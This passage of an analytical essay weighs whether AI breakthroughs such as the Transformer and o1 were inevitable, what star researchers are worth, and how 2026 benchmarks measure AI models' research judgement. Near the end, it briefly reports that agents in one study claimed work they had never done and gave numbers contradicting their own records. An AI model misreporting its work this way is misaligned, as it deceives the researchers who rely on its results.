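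| 10% | 6.6 years | 12% |
| 50% | 1 year | About one in a million |

Most papers are in the first two rows, which means that if one of them hadn't been written, probably no one else would have published the same finding for decades. But most papers are unimportant. In structural biology, far more teams work on the proteins that look most valuable in advance, and the most popular group of proteins receives almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy concludes that many people are already trying to discover the ideas they can see will be important. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

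History offers some support. The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. The mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, and asked every American who might know, before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

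Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, defend Merton with much more data. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old one. They treated papers that had displaced the same work as versions of one breakthrough. A few breakthroughs had many versions, far more than Merton's Poisson model predicts, but Li and colleagues think his main claim still holds.

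Their evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Two papers can displace the same work years apart, and the later author may have read the earlier paper. Li and colleagues cite Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having proposed the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) also points out that a single missing citation can move a paper's score from one end of the measure's scale to the other. Li and colleagues also leave out conference papers, where AI researchers publish much of their most important work, including the Transformer.

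### Who else was close to the Transformer

Eight people at Google wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. Most translation systems then used recurrent networks, which were slow to train because they read a sentence one word at a time, so chips could not work on all the words at once. Many also used attention, a method that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced in 2014. It lets a network weigh each word of the original sentence by its relevance to the word it is about to produce. The Google team removed the recurrence and relied on attention to connect the words.

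A footnote in the paper describes who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first versions. Noam Shazeer contributed the form of attention they used and a way to run several attention calculations side by side. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tested many variants, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez built software that made the experiments much faster. The eight listed their names in random order because they considered their contributions equal.

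Others were close to the Transformer's design. In 2016, Uszkoreit and three Google colleagues used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a translation system that also avoided recurrence. It used convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours, and added attention. Translation was an obviously valuable problem, and several rich companies wanted networks that made better use of their chips, so in Clancy's terms one would expect duplicates.

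However, Facebook's system was not a Transformer. On a standard English-to-German test, the smaller version of Google's model scored 27.3 and Facebook's scored 25.2, although Google's had needed only about a third of the computing power to train. The larger version took three and a half days to train on eight chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that now rents far faster chips, that would cost about $1,300. Hundreds of laboratories could have afforded the final experiment, which supports Sutskever's point, though the team had first tried many variants, which cost more.

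An older precedent supports the other side. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a kind of network that he and two colleagues later showed to be equivalent to a simplified Transformer. Almost nobody took it up, and its main advantages would hardly have been noticeable on the computers of the time.

Without the Google team, somebody would probably have built a model based mainly on attention within a year or two, because the parts were public and a rival had already dropped recurrence. The exact design could have taken longer, and an inferior one might have become the standard first. That could have held the field back, since the Transformer's advantage grew with scale and accounts for most of the measured progress in language-model algorithms up to 2023. Researchers using the inferior design would not have known how much better the Transformer would be at scale, because nobody knew that in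 2017.

### How quickly others matched o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The main steps before and after it were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Google researchers show that models solve more problems if they write out the steps |
| November 2023 | Reuters reports that OpenAI has made progress on a system that can do some mathematics, called Q* |
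| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes a cheaper form of reinforcement learning and uses it to train a mathematics model |
| August 2024 | Researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind show that extra computation at answering time can beat a larger model |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases its o1 preview |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek and Alibaba release previews of reasoning models |
| December 2024 | Google releases an experimental reasoning model |
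| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and an account of the method |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases a model that can reason at length |

DeepSeek previewed its first reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI did, and released R1 just over four months after OpenAI's preview. R1 performed about as well as o1 on many tests. OpenAI had not published its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Even so, DeepSeek's researchers found that rewarding a model mainly for correct final answers could be enough to make it reason for longer and check its own work.

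Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, congratulated DeepSeek on having independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek seems to have worked out much of the method itself, but at least partly after OpenAI had shown that such a method existed. OpenAI had also published charts showing that o1's scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, so every competitor could see what to try. Sutskever made the same point about future advances when he told Patel that a new product won't show rivals how to build it, but will show them that "something different is possible, and that is information".

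Knowing that an approach works can help a lab a lot. A lab that doesn't know has to choose the approach over dozens of others and decide after each failure whether to continue. Once a competitor has succeeded, the lab can put its best people on the problem and treat failures as bugs to fix. Five companies released reasoning models within six months. This is good evidence that labs copy quickly, but weak evidence that all five would have had the idea on their own.

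The entries before September 2024 are better evidence. DeepSeek already had its training method and was using it on mathematics, and other researchers were studying how to use computation when a model answers. Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, and base models had only recently become good enough to solve some hard problems by luck. Several groups were close, though even some of them may have taken a hint from the reports about OpenAI's Q*.

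Properly separating discovery from copying requires dated records of what each lab was trying before its rivals announced anything. Structural biologists have such records because of their confidential database. AI labs presumably have them too, in code and internal messages, but outsiders see them only if a court case or an employee makes them public.

### What one person's absence would have cost

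The expected delay depends heavily on how many other groups are trying. If each group has a 20% chance of finding an idea in any year, independently of the others, the typical wait is about seven months with five groups, 19 months with two, and just over three years with one. Each researcher in a group is therefore much harder to do without when the group has no rivals than when it has four, even if the researchers are equally able in both cases.

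If OpenAI had not built o1, a reasonable guess is that reasoning models would have arrived six months to a year and a half later. The lower figure is a little longer than the four months DeepSeek needed after seeing o1 demonstrated. The upper figure allows for the possibility that labs would have kept spending on larger pretraining runs instead. Without the Transformer, a delay of one to three years seems plausible before something as useful at scale appeared. These are guesses, and delays twice as long can't be ruled out.

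Removing one person would usually have set the field back less than removing the whole team, though not always. If Uszkoreit had worked on something else, his colleagues might never have started. If Shazeer had not joined, their model might have worked but not beaten existing systems, and a manager might have closed the project. Either man could have been essential to the team that year even if the field would have made the same advance without him.

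The best evidence for Sutskever's side of the argument is that some researchers have contributed to several major advances. Kaiser, one of the Transformer paper's eight authors, later helped lead OpenAI's work on o1. Sutskever worked on AlexNet, GPT-3 and the early research behind o1. If important ideas were ready for anyone in the field to find, one would expect the discoveries to be spread more randomly among thousands of researchers. But these people also worked at Google and OpenAI, where they had excellent colleagues and early knowledge of what was working, so their records partly reflect the advantages of working there.

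The missing pieces that Sutskever and Hassabis describe are known to everyone in the field. Hassabis has publicly named continual learning, so every large lab has a reason to work on it, and the first to solve it will probably be only months ahead of the second. A very hard problem could still take a long time to solve, but losing any one researcher should not add much delay. A decade's delay is more likely if progress depends on something whose importance nobody has noticed. In that case one unfashionable researcher could matter enormously, and no company would know to bid for them.

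### What money can do for rare ideas

A funder who can't identify that person can pay for more attempts. If each team independently has a 5% chance of finding an important idea, the chance that at least one finds it is 40% with ten teams and 64% with twenty. Merton used similar reasoning against officials who wanted to stop "wasteful duplication" in science. He thought a second team was probably a waste on a routine problem, but three or four might be a bargain on a fundamental one. If officials support only one team per problem, a discovery that looked inevitable may not happen for a long time.

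The calculation fails if the teams all think alike. Ten teams that will succeed or fail together have the same 5% chance as one. Sutskever thinks teams did think alike during the age of scaling. When Patel asked him what many copies of himself would achieve, he expected diminishing returns because "you want people who think differently". A bidding war can make researchers' thinking more uniform by concentrating them in a few labs with similar plans. Separation also has drawbacks, as Diaconis's lost 20 years show, but the outsiders who moved into a field after a star's death brought ideas that insiders had not been pursuing.

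Money can also buy time. The best-known evidence comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, 2011), which compared two ways of funding American biologists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually funded a specific project for three to five years, expected preliminary results first, and could end the money if the project disappointed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose people instead of projects and appointed them for five years. It was fairly lenient at the first review, encouraged them to change direction, and gave those it dropped about two more years of support.

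Azoulay and his co-authors followed 73 investigators whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared these investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly depended on NIH money, rather than with ordinary NIH grantees, because Hughes picks people who are already doing very well. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the Hughes investigators before their appointments.

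The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than one would expect from the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations. The 96% refers to the number of these highly cited papers, although Nintil quotes a description of it as making scientists "96 percent more likely to produce breakthrough work". About half of the increase came from publishing more, and the rest from each paper being roughly 40% more likely to reach the top 1%. The investigators also moved into newer topics and published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, as one would expect from people who feel free to take risks.

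Hughes also gave its investigators more money, so the study can't fully separate the effect of money from the effects of time and freedom. Hughes's selectors may also have noticed promise that didn't yet show in the scientists' publications. The scientists were already stars or close to it, so the results don't show that long grants would help average researchers as much, or unknown researchers with strange ideas.

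Such grants are small compared with AI pay. UMass Amherst (2024) puts the current Hughes award at roughly $11 million over seven years, renewable after review. Matt Deitke's $250 million would fund 22 such awards. But an AI researcher would also need chips. A year of the award, about $1.6 million, would rent only about 90 top-end chips, even with nothing spent on salaries. That is more than the Transformer team used in any single experiment, but far too little to test whether an idea still works at the size of a frontier model.

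A sensible funder might therefore support many small teams for years and reserve a large amount of computing power for the few ideas that look promising. This would also partly answer Patel's objection, because the teams would not need a frontier lab's chips until they had something to show. Large labs could do this internally, but a lab whose lead lasts months will be tempted to move those researchers onto the next release. Independent companies have more freedom if their investors are patient. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person to take between five and twenty years, which is longer than most stock grants take to vest and possibly longer than many investors will wait.

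## Whether AI systems can supply the scarce judgement

A lab would have less reason to compete for star researchers if AI systems could choose good experiments and come up with good ideas. A researcher can think about only a few problems at once, but a lab that owns a model with equally good judgement can run as many copies as it has chips for.

The AI Futures Project had to rely on guesses about how quickly models gain research taste. During 2026, several groups began to measure parts of research taste. The best model already chooses experiments better than experts do by one measure, but by another it can barely tell a good proposal from a bad one.

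### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divided each project in *TasteVal* between two AI agents to measure taste separately from programming skill. The model they are testing describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The first model then decides what to try next, and this repeats until the project has used 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

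Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. They published a similar task that they left out of the test. In that task, the goal is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages.

They also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and limits, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt. They took the lower of the model's and the expert's final scores and compared how much chip time each had needed to reach it. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

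Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so a lab could buy 32 attempts by the model for the price of one by an expert.

A researcher who made a $10 billion research budget 2.3 times as useful would be worth $13 billion a year, far more than anyone has offered a star. There are good reasons not to value Opus 5.5 that way. The experts cost $119 an hour, or about $250,000 a year full-time, so they were good researchers but probably not stars. The tasks fit on a single chip and usually take less than ten minutes to score, whereas a frontier lab may wait weeks to learn whether an idea works at full size. The multiplier also measures speed on one chip, which doesn't mean that a lab with 2.3 times fewer chips could get the same results in the same time.

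The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Another year at that rate would bring it to 37, and a model would then match an expert's 40-hour result in about 65 minutes, which would require its first or second experiment to work. Final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so models have mainly become quicker at reaching results that an expert could also reach. That saves a lot of money, but a breakthrough requires results that a lab's experts would not have reached.

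Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas directly, by having another model classify 540 of the solutions as tuned versions of a known recipe, combinations of known parts, modifications of a known part, or inventions. The model found no inventions among them or among about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. Forty hours on one chip is not much time to invent something, and the standard was so strict that even the Transformer, which adapted an existing method, might have counted only as a modification.

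Models may depend more than people on having a clear score to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had known the scoring method. Still, researchers at a frontier lab often have to work out for themselves what counts as progress.

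More computing power did seem to improve judgement. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%. That gain was also within the margin of error, but a lab has no comparable way to improve a human researcher's judgement within a week.

Forecasts depend heavily on how fast models' research taste is improving. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the earlier guess in the AI Futures Project's model with their own estimate of this rate, the share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that models are getting better at choosing problems as fast as they are at choosing experiments, but TasteVal does not measure the choice of problems.

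### Judging proposals and next steps

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement at an earlier stage, before anyone has run an experiment. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for research on AI safety, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores were at least two points apart. They then tested whether models could pick the proposal the researchers had preferred in each pair.

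The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have agreed 77% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance.

But its mistakes seem to follow a pattern. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, it was right 69% of the time. If those pairs were among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, and someone tossing a coin would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. This fault may be fairly easy to correct because it is so specific.

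The researchers themselves agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions. That should worry a firm that pays a star for good taste, because even experienced people may not be able to tell whose taste is good until they see the results.

TastyBench, an earlier test that Jaffe and Sherburn cite, used citations to gauge the opinion of the whole field. It ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gathered citations, and asked models which of two ideas would gather them faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. However, those models are now about a year old, and citations partly reflect the authors' fame, which the models could not see.

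For *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed models each session up to that point and asked them what to do next. A judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's answer to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the later Mythos Preview's answer 64% of the time.

That comparison favours the models, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' answers only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% held for all decisions, the researcher would have to take a wrong turn at least two-thirds of the time for a model to beat them more often than not. Models could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher could tell when to listen. A newsletter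 on the report, *6/4*, says that models remain clearly worse than people at deciding which problems to pursue.

The tests' results differ partly because they measure good judgement differently. In TasteVal, a model learns from each result and can recover from a bad choice, and its score doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. In TASTE, it guesses once, without running an experiment, and is scored against the researchers' opinion. A model that rightly saw promise in a proposal they disliked would lose marks, so TASTE cannot show that a model has better taste than the researchers. TasteVal cannot show whether a model has good taste in work where nobody knows how to score the results.

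### New ideas in mathematics

The best evidence that models can have important new ideas comes from mathematics. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems to try, and on 6 October 2026 it released the model's papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Six weeks after the release, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

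djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that dozens of open problems fell within a few months, some to AI alone and some to people who relied heavily on it. As recently as mid-2025, the big news had been AI systems winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Nor did OpenAI's model simply search for counterexamples, which would need more patience than insight. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among its 372 results, or 21%.

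Some of the ideas impressed the people best placed to judge them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative". Both used one of Sauer's favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, though the two problems seemed unrelated. Much of what people admire in a brilliant researcher is the ability to notice that a known method solves a distant problem, although under TasteVal's scheme that might count only as a combination of known parts. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers could use them in all sorts of other ways.

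These ideas were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing power. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on all 4,000 problems, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. Matt Deitke's contract pays him the higher total, $4 million, in just over three weeks. The estimate excludes the cost of building the model, but in this field money now buys insight through computing power.

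AI research lacks two things that made the model's progress in mathematics possible. First, mathematicians had already spent decades deciding which questions were worth answering, so the model did not have to choose them. Second, a wrong proof does little harm. The model made progress on only 9% of the problems, which was good enough because people or software could check its answers at modest cost. More than 40% of the results came with a proof that the program Lean can check automatically.

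A lab that spent $10 million testing each idea, with the same 9% success rate, would spend about $108 million per success. Someone who could double that rate by rejecting bad ideas in advance would save the lab about $54 million per success, which is close to a year of Deitke's pay. TASTE is meant to measure this ability to reject bad ideas before testing them, and it is where models have looked weakest. So an abundance of ideas that are easy to generate could make good taste more valuable in AI research, at least until models acquire it too.

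### Research that nobody can check quickly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they think most tests of that possibility cover only tasks with easily verified answers.

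All three contributed to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tried to test the other side. The team found two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. It gave each paper's main question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any submission, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

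The agents did all the engineering without help. They started with hypotheses close to the ones the human researchers had chosen, but tested them on tiny or artificial data sets and treated the negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing their approach, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. More computing power would not have fixed these failures of judgement, since the agents did not use all they had.

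In a more precise test for Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find an improvement as good as a recent human invention that the models had never seen. The invention was a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts used thousands of dollars of chip time and achieved 15% of the technique's gain.

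Results in other sciences are just as poor. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports on nine agents that wrote 135 follow-ups to papers by scientists at American national laboratories. None met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A lab can't safely trust such agents with its chips, however good their ideas. Working in groups doesn't seem to solve the shortage of ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories reviewed one another's studies. They were good at finding mistakes but produced few new ideas.

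This evidence probably makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of just 0.84 on TasteVal, so Opus 5.5 might do better, although a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Owen and Bye compared the agents with an invention that had already succeeded. The fair comparison is with human teams given the same money and time, most of which would not have found anything as good.

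Training on many small, scorable projects could also close the gap. Labs can train models on anything they can score, and Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that labs have not yet trained models specifically to choose experiments well. If judgement learned on small projects carried over to large, vague ones, models might quickly improve at open-ended research. Otherwise, labs could have models that solve any well-posed problem but still need people to pose the problems. None of these tests shows which will happen.

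### What this does to a star's value

For now, models seem to make star researchers more useful, because each good decision matters more when one person can direct more work. Agents can do the engineering, so a person with good ideas no longer needs a large team to carry them out. Willison (2026) says the best illustration of how thoroughly OpenAI adopted this way of working in 2026 is its chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents.

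That lasts only as long as the person decides better than the model would. A star's worth depends on his or her advantage over the best alternative, which may soon be a model. The following invented example has a lab that triples its research compute every year, about as fast as OpenAI has been increasing its spending:

| Year | Research compute | Best alternative to the star | Star's advantage | Star's worth that year |
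|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | Another researcher | 1% | $100 million |
| 2 | $30 billion | Another researcher | 1% | $300 million |
| 3 | $90 billion | A model | 0.2% | $180 million |
| 4 | $270 billion | A model | None | Nothing |

The star's value triples just before it starts to fall, so pay would be high shortly before models replaced stars' judgement. High pay today is therefore weak evidence that models won't replace it.

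Hiring in 2026 fits this early stage. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have some of the best models, still recruited Noam Shazeer and John Jumper that June, so they evidently did not think their models made such people unnecessary. But the hires do not show how much the companies valued the two men's judgement, as opposed to their know-how or reputation.

Investors seem to be betting both that AI systems can supply the scarce judgement and that they can't. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the analyst Michael Spencer as observing that the latest very large first funding rounds went to start-ups working on AI that improves itself. Some of these companies, such as Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop, have famous founders, so their investors are paying star researchers to automate part of the researchers' own work.

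The length of star researchers' contracts would be a better sign than their size of whether labs expect models to supply judgement. In May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios there was a more than 60% chance that a model would have trained its own successor from start to finish by the end of 2028. Clark's company sells AI, and a model could train a successor without having any original ideas. But a four-year stock grant signed in December 2026 would run for two years beyond that date. A lab that shared Clark's view and also expected models to supply judgement would want to pay stars more at the start and promise them less later. Deitke's contract, which could pay the most in its first year, roughly fits that pattern, though Meta also had other reasons to hurry.

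If models come to supply the judgement, their effect on competition between labs will depend on who can use them. A model that every lab can rent would speed up the field without putting any lab ahead. A lab that kept its best model to itself, as OpenAI did with the one behind its October results, could gain a lead that rivals could not take away by hiring a single researcher. Those rivals would then have a strong reason to bid for the people who had trained the model.
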